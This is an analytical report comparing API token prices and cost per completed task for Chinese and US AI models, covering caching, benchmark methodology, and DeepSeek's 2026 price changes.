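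GPT-6 Luna had a lower input price than the Chinese models in the table. For the mix of 2 million fresh, 8 million cached and 1 million output tokens, it cost $0.78. Qwen3.8-Flash cost $0.75 at Alibaba's global price and $0.96 at its international price. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.92 off-peak, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash $1.02 and GLM-5.3-Flash $1.04. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna had cost 2.3 times as much as Qwen3.8-Flash for this mix. A month later, its successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost 4 per cent more than Qwen3.8-Flash at the global price.

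This near-tie depends on the exchange rate and the length of requests. At about 6.5 yuan to the dollar, Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash would cost the same. For long requests, OpenAI doubles Luna's input price and raises its output price by half, whereas Qwen3.8-Flash has flat rates up to a million tokens. If every request counted as long, the mix would cost $1.31 on Luna and still $0.75 on Qwen3.8-Flash.

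DeepSeek is clearly cheaper when most of the input is cached. In the third mix, V4.1 Flash costs $0.12 off-peak, compared with $0.17 for Luna and at least $0.21 for Qwen3.8-Flash. DeepSeek cut the cache-hit price by more than half with the new model, and noted in its launch notice that cache hits often account for much of an agent's cost. V4.1 Flash is now cheaper than Qwen3.8-Flash off-peak when the cached tokens exceed about 3 times the fresh tokens plus 17 times the output tokens.

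With the new prices, the earlier comparison that put Alibaba's price at a third of DeepSeek's is right only for peak output. At its lower price, Qwen3.8-Flash costs 39 per cent as much as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash for peak input and 33 per cent as much for peak output. Off-peak, it costs 78 per cent as much for input and 66 per cent as much for output.

The price gap between Alibaba and OpenAI has almost closed, but Google and Anthropic still charge much more than the Chinese companies. The middle mix costs $5.85 with Gemini 3.7 Flash and $7.80 with Claude Haiku 4.5, about 8 and 10 times as much as with Qwen. Google's price will double in January, when an introductory offer ends.

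Caching also narrows the price gap between flagships. Claude Fable 5.2 costs six times as much as GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare for fresh input and nine times as much for output, but less for a cache hit. The middle mix costs $57.60 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $9.28 with GLM-5.3, a ratio of 6.2. The mostly cached mix costs $7.56 and $3.27, a ratio of 2.3.

Open weights give customers another way to pay less for a Chinese model. The comparison site ModelIndex.ai listed 35 sellers of Zhipu's flash model on 12 October, in *GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The cheapest Chinese option was one of these sellers, the outside host StreamLake, which charged $0.06 for input, $0.012 for a cache hit and $0.20 for output. The middle mix would cost $0.42 there, 60 per cent less than from Zhipu itself and 47 per cent less than with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

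### Models of similar ability

The labels "flash" and "flagship" are a poor guide to how one company's model compares with another's. DeepSeek says, for example, that its V4.1 Flash did better in tests by several parties than its flagship V4-Pro, which cost more than three times as much. According to Yotta Labs, DeepSeek planned to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash from 14 September, but reversed the decision.

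Price alone is also a poor basis for comparison. In late August, Google still sold Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older and presumably much weaker model, at $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output. Its input price was slightly lower than Qwen3.8-Flash's, and its output price was the same. Matching models by test results is more useful, although the available matches are rough.

Among the cheap models, DeepSeek V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna are the closest match. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes them as similar in intelligence, based on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. At late-August prices, the middle mix cost 12.0 yuan on Luna and 7.9 yuan on V4-Flash off-peak, which made V4-Flash about a third cheaper, but at peak hours it was about a third more expensive. A customer with constant traffic all week would have saved around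 20 per cent with DeepSeek, a much smaller price difference than the one between Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

GLM-5.3, a Chinese flagship, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, a US flash model, have similar scores on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of lengthy software engineering tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 66.9, according to 吕, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports 65.3 for its model. The middle mix costs 62.4 yuan on GLM-5.3 at its mainland price and 39.8 yuan on Gemini, which is 36 per cent cheaper. GLM-5.3 will become the cheaper of the two in January, when Google's introductory offer ends and the Gemini cost rises to 79.6 yuan. Both scores come from the models' developers, which may have tested under different conditions, and the models could be further apart on other kinds of work.

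The price gap with Claude is larger. Claude Opus 4.8 costs about six times as much as GLM-5.3 for output, but it scored lower in Zhipu's own coding test, with 29.5 per cent at its highest setting against 31.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 at a high reasoning setting. Claude Fable 5 costs 12 times as much as GLM-5.3 for output and scored higher, with 39.5 per cent against 34.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 at its maximum setting.

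The most extreme comparison comes from 晚点LatePost. In an internal Zhipu evaluation, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Claude Opus 4.8. Its output price abroad is $0.50, while Opus 4.8 charges $25, or 50 times as much. Zhipu had an obvious interest in the result, and one index score does not show that the models are interchangeable for customers. Opus 4.8 is also unusually expensive for a US model. If DeepSWE is a fair guide, Gemini 3.7 Flash offers roughly similar coding ability for $3.75, which is 7.5 times the price of GLM-5.3-Flash.

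Comparing models of similar ability therefore narrows the price gap considerably, though the amount varies widely. In these examples, the US model ranges from somewhat cheaper to 50 times as expensive, and the highest ratios are all for Anthropic models. Qwen3.8-Flash is harder to match with rivals because Alibaba mainly compares it with its own Qwen3.7-Plus.

Some customers also pay more for a stronger model that they need only for certain tasks. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, quotes an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as good as Claude for about 70 per cent of daily work. GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 for output, less than half the price of Claude Sonnet 5, but the lower price may not help him with the other 30 per cent.

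### What list prices leave out

Customers may pay less than the list price. MiniMax lists M3 at $0.60 for input and $2.40 for output but permanently discounts it by half. Google gives its introductory discount on Gemini 3.7 Flash as credits after the customer has spent the money. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, and Google offers lower rates to customers who commit to a level of spending. Large customers of Chinese or US providers may therefore pay much less than the tables show, but the size of their discounts is private.

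Half-price batch processing affects the ranking less because Alibaba, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer it. DeepSeek's off-peak rate has a similar effect for work that can wait until the evening.

Before launch, Zhipu let developers try GLM-5.3-Flash for free under the name Ox Alpha, and they used more than 50 trillion tokens in five days, according to 晚点LatePost. That usage would have cost about 28 million yuan, or $4 million, at the later mainland list price and with the middle mix above. MiniMax and Anthropic give new customers small amounts of free credit, useful mainly for testing.

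For very cheap models, charges for extra services can exceed the charge for tokens. Zhipu, OpenAI and Anthropic all charge about one cent for a web search. One cent also buys 20,000 output tokens on GLM-5.3-Flash at the international price. For an agent that searches often, searches could therefore cost more than tokens, and a 10 or 20 per cent difference in token prices would barely change the total bill.

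Speed varies even between sellers of the same model at the same price. In the October figures from *GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed*, Zhipu's own service took 3.8 seconds to begin its answer and produced 43 tokens per second. Fireworks, a US host with identical prices, took 0.6 seconds and produced 158 tokens per second. Several developers charge extra for faster service. MiniMax charges 1.5 times the standard rate for priority access to M3, and Anthropic charges double for a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast.

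Very low prices on comparison sites can mislead. The same ModelIndex.ai page advertises GLM-5.3-Flash from $0.032 for input and $0.20 for output, but different companies charge those two prices. The host with the lowest input price charges $1.20 for output, more than twice Zhipu's rate. It also stores the model's parameters in a 4-bit format, compared with 8 bits at Zhipu, which saves memory but can make the answers less accurate. Another company charges the same price as Zhipu, but its service was available only 95.7 per cent of the time.

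Alibaba charges a larger surcharge than its US rivals for keeping data in a particular region. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google add 10 per cent on the models that support regional processing. For the middle mix, keeping requests in the United States adds 28 per cent at Alibaba Cloud, raising the Qwen bill to $0.96. GPT-6 Luna would cost $0.86 with OpenAI's surcharge, if OpenAI offers the regional option for that model. An American company with strict rules on data location could therefore find the US model cheaper.

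Many customers in mainland China cannot choose freely between the Chinese and US providers in the table. Anthropic does not sell its services there, and Liu describes a video creator in Chengdu who used Claude through a VPN, paid through an intermediary and repeatedly lost his accounts. For customers like him, the official dollar price does not include the cost of getting access or reflect the risk of losing it, so Alibaba's closest competitors are the other Chinese sellers.

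## What a completed task costs

Cost per task is what a customer pays for one finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a fix to a program. A model with lower token prices can cost more per task. In September 2026, Qwen3.8-Flash's list prices for fresh input and output were lower than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's peak-hour prices, but its tasks cost 37 per cent more in tests by Artificial Analysis.

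### Why cheap tokens can lead to a large bill

Some models generate many more tokens than others to do the same work. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that running its benchmarks on DeepSeek V4-Pro took 190 million output tokens and cost more than the $948 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, despite V4-Pro's low token prices.

The number of steps in a task often matters even more, because an agent resends the earlier conversation with every call. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 10-step task resends 90,000 tokens in total and a 20-step task resends 380,000, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the input. Mistakes and retries add steps, and resending the record of failed attempts adds to the cost.

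Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, shows how large this effect can be. It took 64 steps per task on a test of office work, compared with 14 for its predecessor, and its input grew 15-fold, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. The extra steps brought a much better score, but the average cost per task across all of Artificial Analysis' benchmarks rose from $0.54 to $1.13, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher and cost $0.86 per task, although Moonshot's prices were higher, at $3 for input and $15 for output, compared with Alibaba's $2 and $6.

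A September update of the same flagship used 14.6 billion input tokens and 151 million output tokens on a later set of benchmarks, or 97 input tokens for each output token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*. At $6 per million tokens, the output cost about $900. The input would have cost about $3,650 even if every input token had come from the cache. The average task cost $10.03.

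Small models can be expensive in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists the model at $0.50 for input and $3.00 for output, but reports a cost of $3.53 per task. The model processed nearly 10 billion input tokens in total.

### How Artificial Analysis measures it

Artificial Analysis runs each model on a group of benchmarks and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. Since June it has also published the average cost of a task. It multiplies the tokens that a model used by the developer's prices, or by the median price across sellers where the developer has no service of its own. It then combines the benchmarks as follows:

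cost per task = sum over all benchmarks of (weight × token bill ÷ number of tasks)

The weights favour long tasks. In version 5.0.1 of the index, AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks and a weight of 15 per cent. Each task belongs to a simulated business project lasting several weeks, and the model can take up to 500 turns to search files and produce documents. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, has the same weight but 3,000 short questions, so one Briefcase task counts about 33 times as much as one Omniscience question. The other seven benchmarks cover programming, science, office software, long documents and difficult academic questions.

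Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models write as many tokens as their developers allow, and generally scores the first attempt. It retries requests that fail for technical reasons up to 30 times. For caching, it uses regular measurements of each model's cache hit rate rather than the rate on the day of the test.

Many models also have several reasoning settings, which Artificial Analysis lists separately. Its figures for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are for the highest setting, "max". When DeepSeek introduced three levels for its V4 models in August, it recommended "max" only for very complex work, "high" for everyday agents and "low" for simple tasks, according to Yicai (第一财经). Customers who followed similar advice with V4.1 Flash would probably pay less per task than the published figure.

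Artificial Analysis changes its benchmarks often, which changes both the cost per task and the scores. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in July and about $2.00 on the version in use in October, at the same token prices. LLMBase's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* lists a score of 55.8 for Alibaba's new flash model, apparently from its launch. The model scored 40 on version 4.3 in September and 28 more recently, because the tests became harder. Costs per task are therefore comparable only within the same benchmark version.

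### Qwen3.8-Flash and its closest match

The available figures for Alibaba's model apply the hosted model's international prices to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open-weights version. The hosted model's real cost will differ if it generates a different amount of text. The next table combines figures from two Artificial Analysis comparisons, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* and *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*, all from version 4.3. Grok is a US model from SpaceXAI.

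| Model | Score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost of whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 40 | 108,000 | $0.37 | $363 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | 40 | 89,000 | $0.27 | $477 | 7 |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | 39 | 27,000 | $1.04 | $1,404 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (high) | 32 | 44,000 | $1.79 | $2,086 | 7 |

Alibaba's model was much cheaper per task than the two US models, but the gap was smaller than the gap in token prices. Grok 4.5 cost about 13 times as much per token for both input and output, but only 2.8 times as much per task, partly because it wrote a quarter as many tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 cost 13 times as much per input token and 21 times as much per output token, but 4.8 times as much per task.

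Alibaba's model and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had the same score, but V4.1 Flash cost less per task, even though the comparison used DeepSeek's peak prices. At off-peak prices, the same task would cost about $0.14 with V4.1 Flash. Alibaba's lower mainland price would not make its model the cheaper one, because that price is at most about 22 per cent below the one in the test, and the task would still cost at least $0.29.

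Output length explains little of the difference. At $0.47 per million, Alibaba's 108,000 output tokens cost about $0.05, or 14 per cent of its cost per task. Most of the other $0.32 must be for input. DeepSeek's output cost twice as much, about $0.11, but everything else cost only $0.16.

Cached input is the likely reason, since a cache hit cost $0.016 per million tokens at Alibaba and $0.006 at DeepSeek. If both models processed the same amount of input and neither bill included a fee for storing text in the cache, the bills imply about 18 million cached tokens and 0.2 million fresh ones per task. The real amounts surely differ between the models, but a similar mix would explain why the task cost less on DeepSeek even though it charged twice as much for fresh input.

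The order reverses for the whole index, which costs 24 per cent less to run with Alibaba's model. That total adds up all the bills, so the thousands of short questions count for more. They need little cached input, and DeepSeek's higher output price has a larger effect. Alibaba might therefore be cheaper for customers with mostly short questions, and DeepSeek for those with long agent tasks.

DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash in October without changing its token prices. In later figures, the September version cost $0.40 per task and the October version $0.26, a fall of 35 per cent. Artificial Analysis had earlier measured the September version at $0.27, so the tests or the caching rates had probably changed. Because token prices stayed the same, the October version must have been cheaper per task because it used fewer tokens or took more of them from the cache.

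### GLM-5.3-Flash and cheap US models

It is unclear whether Zhipu's model or Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next costs less per task, because their published costs come from different versions of Artificial Analysis' index. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* reported launch-day costs for Zhipu's model of $0.09 per task and $138 for the whole index on version 4.1.1, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next cost $0.37 per task on version 4.3. Their launch scores, 57 for Zhipu's model and 55.8 for Alibaba's, suggest that they were similar in ability, and their international token prices are almost the same.

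GLM-5.3-Flash was cheap even though it produced 150 million output tokens, compared with a median of 64 million for models in its price range. Its output cost $75 at $0.50 per million tokens, a little over half the total bill.

Several US models had similar scores in August and early September, apparently on the same version of the index:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57 | $0.09 |
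| Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh), from Meta | 57 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 59 | $0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 57 | $2.03 |

The Gemini figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), which also puts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at $0.53 on its highest setting. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 5 times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash for input tokens, 7.5 times as much for output tokens and 6.4 times as much per task, so token prices were a good guide to the difference in task cost. They were a poorer guide for Claude Opus 4.8, which had 50 times the output price of GLM-5.3-Flash but cost 23 times as much per task.

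OpenAI's cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was a closer rival to the Chinese models. OpenAI cut its price by 80 per cent on 30 July, but Artificial Analysis found the next day that a task still cost about 60 per cent less on DeepSeek V4-Flash. The two models scored 50 and 51. A main reason for the lower cost was DeepSeek's discount of about 98 per cent on cached input, compared with 90 per cent at most other companies.

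DeepSeek's price increase in August ended this advantage, at least during the day in China. V4-Flash had cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run*. Its new peak prices were three to five times as high, depending on the type of token. With the same token use, a task on V4-Flash would have cost at least a quarter more than on Luna at peak hours, and about 60 to 100 per cent as much off-peak.

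The Next Web also reports that V4-Flash could complete the full set of benchmarks for about three cents, but that must be the average cost per task, because the article's 86 cents for Kimi K3 matches that model's cost per task. Running the whole index on V4-Flash cost $113 in April.

US companies have also lowered the cost of a task. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored the same as the model it replaced in July but cost $0.50 per task instead of $0.59, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. In November, Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task. Chinese sellers are therefore competing with US prices that were already falling.

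### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro did not get cheaper

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October at $2 for input and $10 for output, down from $3 and $15 for Kimi K3. Cache hits cost a tenth of the input price on both models, so all three prices fell by a third. The cost per task still rose from $2.00 to $2.11, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. K3.1 Pro wrote 14 per cent more output tokens than K3. If the rest of its token use had grown at the same rate, the cost per task would have fallen to $1.52.

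The most likely explanation is that the new model read much more cached input. Moonshot sells a faster version of K3.1 Pro at twice the price, except for cache hits, which cost the same on both (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On version 5.0.1 of the index, a task cost $3.68 on the standard model and $4.42 on the fast one (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi*). If both used the same tokens, the standard model's output and fresh input cost $0.74, the difference between the two, and cache hits cost the other $2.94, or 80 per cent of the bill. At $0.20 per million, that is nearly 15 million cached tokens per task.

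The $2.11 figure comes from an earlier version of the index, where the share may have been different. If it was also 80 per cent, cached input must have grown by 75 per cent, from about 4.8 million tokens per task on K3 to 8.4 million on K3.1 Pro. Agents resend the whole conversation at each step, so about a third more steps would be enough to cause this increase.

Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. K3 itself had taken 83 turns per AA-Briefcase task, compared with 54 for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports especially large gains for K3.1 Pro in work that involves repeated coding, debugging and revision. A model that checks and revises its work more often would take more steps.

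Other causes seem too small to explain the $0.59, because on the same 80 per cent estimate everything except cache hits cost about $0.42 per task. That $0.42 includes any charges for storing text, which TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists at $2 per million tokens for five minutes and $4 for an hour. It also includes any extra cost from a lower rate of cache hits, which could have played a part because fresh input costs ten times as much as a hit.

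The price gap between K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's best-scoring model at the time, was larger per task than per token. Opus 5.5's list prices were twice as high, but its tasks cost about 2.8 times as much, according to 송 (2026) in the Korean news outlet WikiTree (위키트리). K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Opus 5.5 scored 58.

### Time, failed work and checking

Two jobs with the same token bill can take very different amounts of time. In a trade-press test, two coding set-ups each cost about 6.5 yuan, but one took 55 minutes and the other 121. If a developer who costs 100 yuan an hour had to wait for the result, the extra 66 minutes would cost 110 yuan, about 17 times the token bill, though the delay would probably cost nothing if the job ran overnight.

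Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is also slow. It took 24 minutes per task on version 4.3, more than three times as long as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Kimi K3.1 Pro customers can pay for a faster version, which cuts the time per task from 39 minutes to 16. It doubles most token prices but raises the cost of a task by only 20 per cent, because most of the bill is for cached input.

Artificial Analysis' averages also include failed tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a difficult test of command-line work, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 27 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 5 per cent. If each attempt cost the index average, one success would cost about $1.50 with Alibaba's model, $1 with DeepSeek's and $36 with Anthropic's. The actual figures depend on the cost of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Customers also can't count on four attempts to complete a given task, because a model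 that fails a task once will often fail it again.

For cheap models, human checking can cost more than tokens. Ten minutes of checking at 100 yuan an hour costs 17 yuan, or about $2.45, compared with $0.37 for the average task on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A more expensive model that makes fewer mistakes could therefore save money overall. Grok 4.5 may be an example. It scored 25 on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored −10, meaning it gave more wrong answers than right ones. For work that depends on the model's own factual knowledge, less checking could make up for Grok's extra $0.67 per task.

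Most API requests are probably also much simpler than these benchmarks. Summarising the 20,000-token report from the earlier example costs about $0.003 on Qwen3.8-Flash, less than a hundredth of the cost of the average benchmark task. Token prices are a fairly good guide to the bill when there is no cached input and the summary length is fixed. The index is mainly in English, so it may be a poor guide to the cost of work in Chinese.

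Real customers also seem to reuse less of their input than the benchmarks do. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to model providers, reports its customers' use of Qwen3.8-Flash in *Qwen*. On the route that carried 88 per cent of the tokens, 86 per cent of the input came from the cache, and customers paid an average of $0.035 per million input tokens. On the other route, 47 per cent came from the cache, and customers paid an average of $0.088.

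If 86 per cent of input came from the cache, input on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would cost $0.048 per million tokens at peak hours, more than on Qwen3.8-Flash. DeepSeek's input is cheaper at those hours only when at least about 94 per cent of it is cached. So the average OpenRouter customer would pay less for Qwen3.8-Flash at peak hours if both models used the same number of tokens, even though DeepSeek was cheaper in the benchmark.

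## How Chinese and US prices have moved since 2024

Chinese API prices fell sharply in 2024, rose in early 2026, fell in May and June, and rose again in July and August. Since September, new models have mostly cost less than the ones they replaced. US companies began cutting prices in late July, most sharply for their cheapest models. Prices have changed direction so often that they can appear to have risen or fallen a lot, depending on which two dates are compared.

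### From the 2024 price war to the summer of 2026

The price war began in May 2024, when DeepSeek launched its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens. In mid-May, ByteDance priced Doubao Pro, its best model at the time, at 0.8 yuan and claimed this was 99 per cent below the industry average for business customers. That would put the average at about 80 yuan.

*The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) reports that Alibaba cut the prices of some Qwen models by up to 97 per cent on 21 May 2024. Hours later the search company Baidu made two of its lighter Ernie models free for businesses. The next day iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition, cut its price to 0.21 yuan per 10,000 input tokens. That is 21 yuan per million, still 26 times ByteDance's price.

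More than two years after ByteDance set its input price at 0.8 yuan, Alibaba charged the same for Qwen3.8-Flash. Input to Alibaba's mid-2025 flash model had cost as little as 0.15 yuan. Qwen3.8-Flash is far more capable than any model on sale in 2024, so customers still get much more for their money.

DeepSeek's next big launch was R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. Its output price was 16 yuan, about 3 per cent of the price of OpenAI's o1, according to *DeepSeek涨价，"价格屠夫"梁文锋"收刀"* by the business outlet 雷达财经 (2026). OpenAI cut the price of o1's successor, o3, by 80 per cent in June 2025, which Global Times wrongly lists among the cuts of June 2026.

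Chinese prices began to rise in early 2026. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard lists Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, Baidu AI Cloud and Zhipu among the companies that raised prices during the year. By late August, Tencent Cloud had announced two increases and Zhipu had made three.

DeepSeek, by contrast, cut its prices. It released a preview of its V4 models in April, with V4-Pro listed at 12 yuan for input and 24 for output. On 26 April it cut the cache-hit price of all its models to a tenth, and took a further 75 per cent off every V4-Pro price until the end of May. On 22 May it made that discount permanent. Customers had already been paying the lower price for almost a month, though many news reports treated the announcement as a new 75 per cent cut. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) found in August that several price trackers still listed V4-Pro at four times its real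 price.

Other Chinese companies also cut prices in those weeks. Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, and Global Times together list these:

- Xiaomi made its MiMo-V2.5 models up to 99 per cent cheaper in late May. The 99 per cent applied to cached input.
- MiniMax halved the price of M3, which it had only just released.
- Tencent cut the price of its own Hy-MT2-Pro by nearly 70 per cent and halved what it charged for MiniMax-M3.
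- Alibaba offered 50 per cent off Qwen3.7-Max, its newest model, for the "618" shopping festival in June.
- ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 Mini, a video generator, at half the price of the standard version.

The list overstates how much providers cut prices. Alibaba's offer was temporary, ByteDance's was for a new, smaller model, and Tencent probably passed on MiniMax's discount. The lasting cuts to text models came from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

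Moonshot then launched Kimi K3 in July at 100 yuan for output, 50 times the price of DeepSeek V4-Flash at the time. 吕 reports an increase of two to three times over Moonshot's previous model, while 雷达财经 reports nearly four. Both figures would fit a new price just under four times the old one, which is an increase of just under three times.

### DeepSeek's rise in August and cut in September

DeepSeek warned customers in early August of a large price increase, and published the new prices on 13 August with the official release of V4-Pro. The last column of the table is the cost of 2 million tokens of fresh input, 8 million of cached input and 1 million of output, the middle mix from the earlier price comparison.

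| Yuan per million tokens | Cache hit | Fresh input | Output | Bill for the mix, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, before 17 August | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 4.16 |
| V4-Flash, off-peak, from 17 August | 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| V4-Flash, peak, from 17 August | 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 15.8 |
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak, from 10 September | 0.02 | 1 | 4 | 6.16 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak, from 10 September | 0.04 | 2 | 8 | 12.3 |
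| V4-Pro, list price at April launch | 1 | 12 | 24 | 56 |
| V4-Pro, before 17 August | 0.025 | 3 | 6 | 12.2 |
| V4-Pro, off-peak, from 17 August | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| V4-Pro, peak, from 17 August | 0.3 | 9 | 27 | 47.4 |

The maximum increase of 1,100 per cent reported in headlines such as Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) applies only to cached input on V4-Pro at peak hours, which rose from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan. For the mix in the table, the V4-Pro bill rose by 289 per cent at peak hours and 94 per cent off-peak, and the V4-Flash bill rose by 280 and 90 per cent.

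Even at peak hours, V4-Pro cost 15 per cent less for this mix than at its April list price, so DeepSeek had withdrawn most of a very large discount. However, few customers can have paid the April list price for long, and V4-Flash cost more in August than it ever had before.

DeepSeek said it was adjusting prices "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*), and it also wanted customers to move work to quieter hours. It was clearly short of capacity. On 4 August OpenCode, a coding tool whose users had flocked to V4-Flash, warned of errors caused by the shortage, and some of DeepSeek's own API customers could hardly use the service that morning. Computing power was scarce across China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, estimated that demand for AI computing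 grew by 417 per cent in the year to the first quarter, while usable supply grew by 128 per cent, according to 雷达财经.

A shortage at busy hours explains why DeepSeek charges double then, but it explains less well why V4-Flash output also became 2.25 times as expensive outside those hours. DeepSeek may have been short of chips around the clock, or it may have wanted more revenue. Rai notes that the company was raising a large sum from investors and preparing to go public, possibly within the year. Higher prices would help with both, though DeepSeek did not mention this.

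Developers complained, and one told 第一财经 that DeepSeek was no longer cheap and now cost the same as similar models. That was roughly true among Chinese flagships, since V4-Pro's peak prices were close to those of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Anthropic's most expensive model still cost 13 times as much as V4-Pro for output at peak hours and 25 times as much off-peak.

DeepSeek's higher prices for V4-Flash lasted 24 days, until it replaced the model with V4.1 Flash on 10 September. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives the new prices in yuan. Off-peak prices fell by 60 per cent for cache hits, 33 per cent for fresh input and 11 per cent for output. This returned both off-peak input prices to their pre-August levels, but output still cost twice as much as before August off-peak and four times as much at peak hours. For the mix in the table, the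 off-peak bill was 48 per cent higher than in July, and the peak bill was almost three times as high.

DeepSeek said it made this cut because the new design is cheaper to run. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. According to DeepSeek's launch notice, the model's KV cache needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk storage that the previous generation's did. The price changes fit this explanation well. The price of cache hits, where DeepSeek says it saved most, fell furthest, and the price of input, which uses half as many active parameters as output, fell by more than the output price. If DeepSeek had only wanted to undercut Alibaba's and Zhipu's new flash models, it would probably have cut its output price by more than 11 per cent, because that price was the furthest above theirs.

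The two explanations are compatible, however. A cheaper design lets a provider cut prices, while competition affects how much of the saving customers receive. Investors expected rivals to suffer. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 8 per cent in Hong Kong that day, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026).

#### When peak pricing began

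DeepSeek (2026) set the start of its peak pricing at 16:00 UTC on 16 August, which is midnight on 17 August in Beijing. This is why some reports give the date as the 16th. Sources disagree on whether peak pricing started in July or August and whether it covers weekends, but DeepSeek still stated on its price page on 5 August that it would come "soon", on a date to be announced, and would apply every day.

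The July date seems to come from articles that treated DeepSeek's plans as fact. The company had planned to release the official V4-Pro and introduce peak pricing in mid-July, but the release came almost a month late, according to Internet Info Agency's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Launch Delayed; API Prices Surge Up to 1100%* (2026).

The two accounts of weekend pricing were each correct at different times. The new prices took effect on a Monday and at first applied every day, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek-V4系列今日起价格上涨* (2026) reported that morning. DeepSeek then made weekends off-peak from Sunday 23 August, so Saturday 22 August was the only weekend day with peak prices. DeepSeek's price page has since listed peak hours as Monday to Friday. The change halves weekend bills, as The Standard suggested it could, only for work done entirely in the former peak hours. A service with constant traffic would save 23 per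 cent at weekends.

### Price cuts in the United States

While DeepSeek was preparing to raise its prices, US companies were lowering theirs. These changes were of very different kinds, although Chinese and Singaporean newspapers described them as a general retreat by Silicon Valley.

| Model | Change | Output price, $ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI cut an existing price by 80 per cent | 6.00 to 1.20 |
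| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI cut an existing price by 20 per cent | 15.00 to 12.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google launched it at half price until 31 December | 3.75 instead of 7.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic dropped a planned increase | stays at 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic launched it at half the price of Fable 5 | 25.00 |

Luna's input price fell from $1 to $0.20 on 30 July; 吕 incorrectly gives the date as 4 August. The earlier output prices for Luna and Terra are calculated from the size of the cuts.

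Opus 5 has the same $25 output price as Opus 4.8, though 吕 also counts it as a price cut. Anthropic kept the price of its Opus models and sold them below a newer, more expensive tier. Only OpenAI lowered the price of models customers were already using.

吕 and Liu both argue that Chinese competition caused these changes, and 吕 points to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. Neither quotes anyone at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic who gives that reason, so the evidence is mostly the timing and pattern of the cuts.

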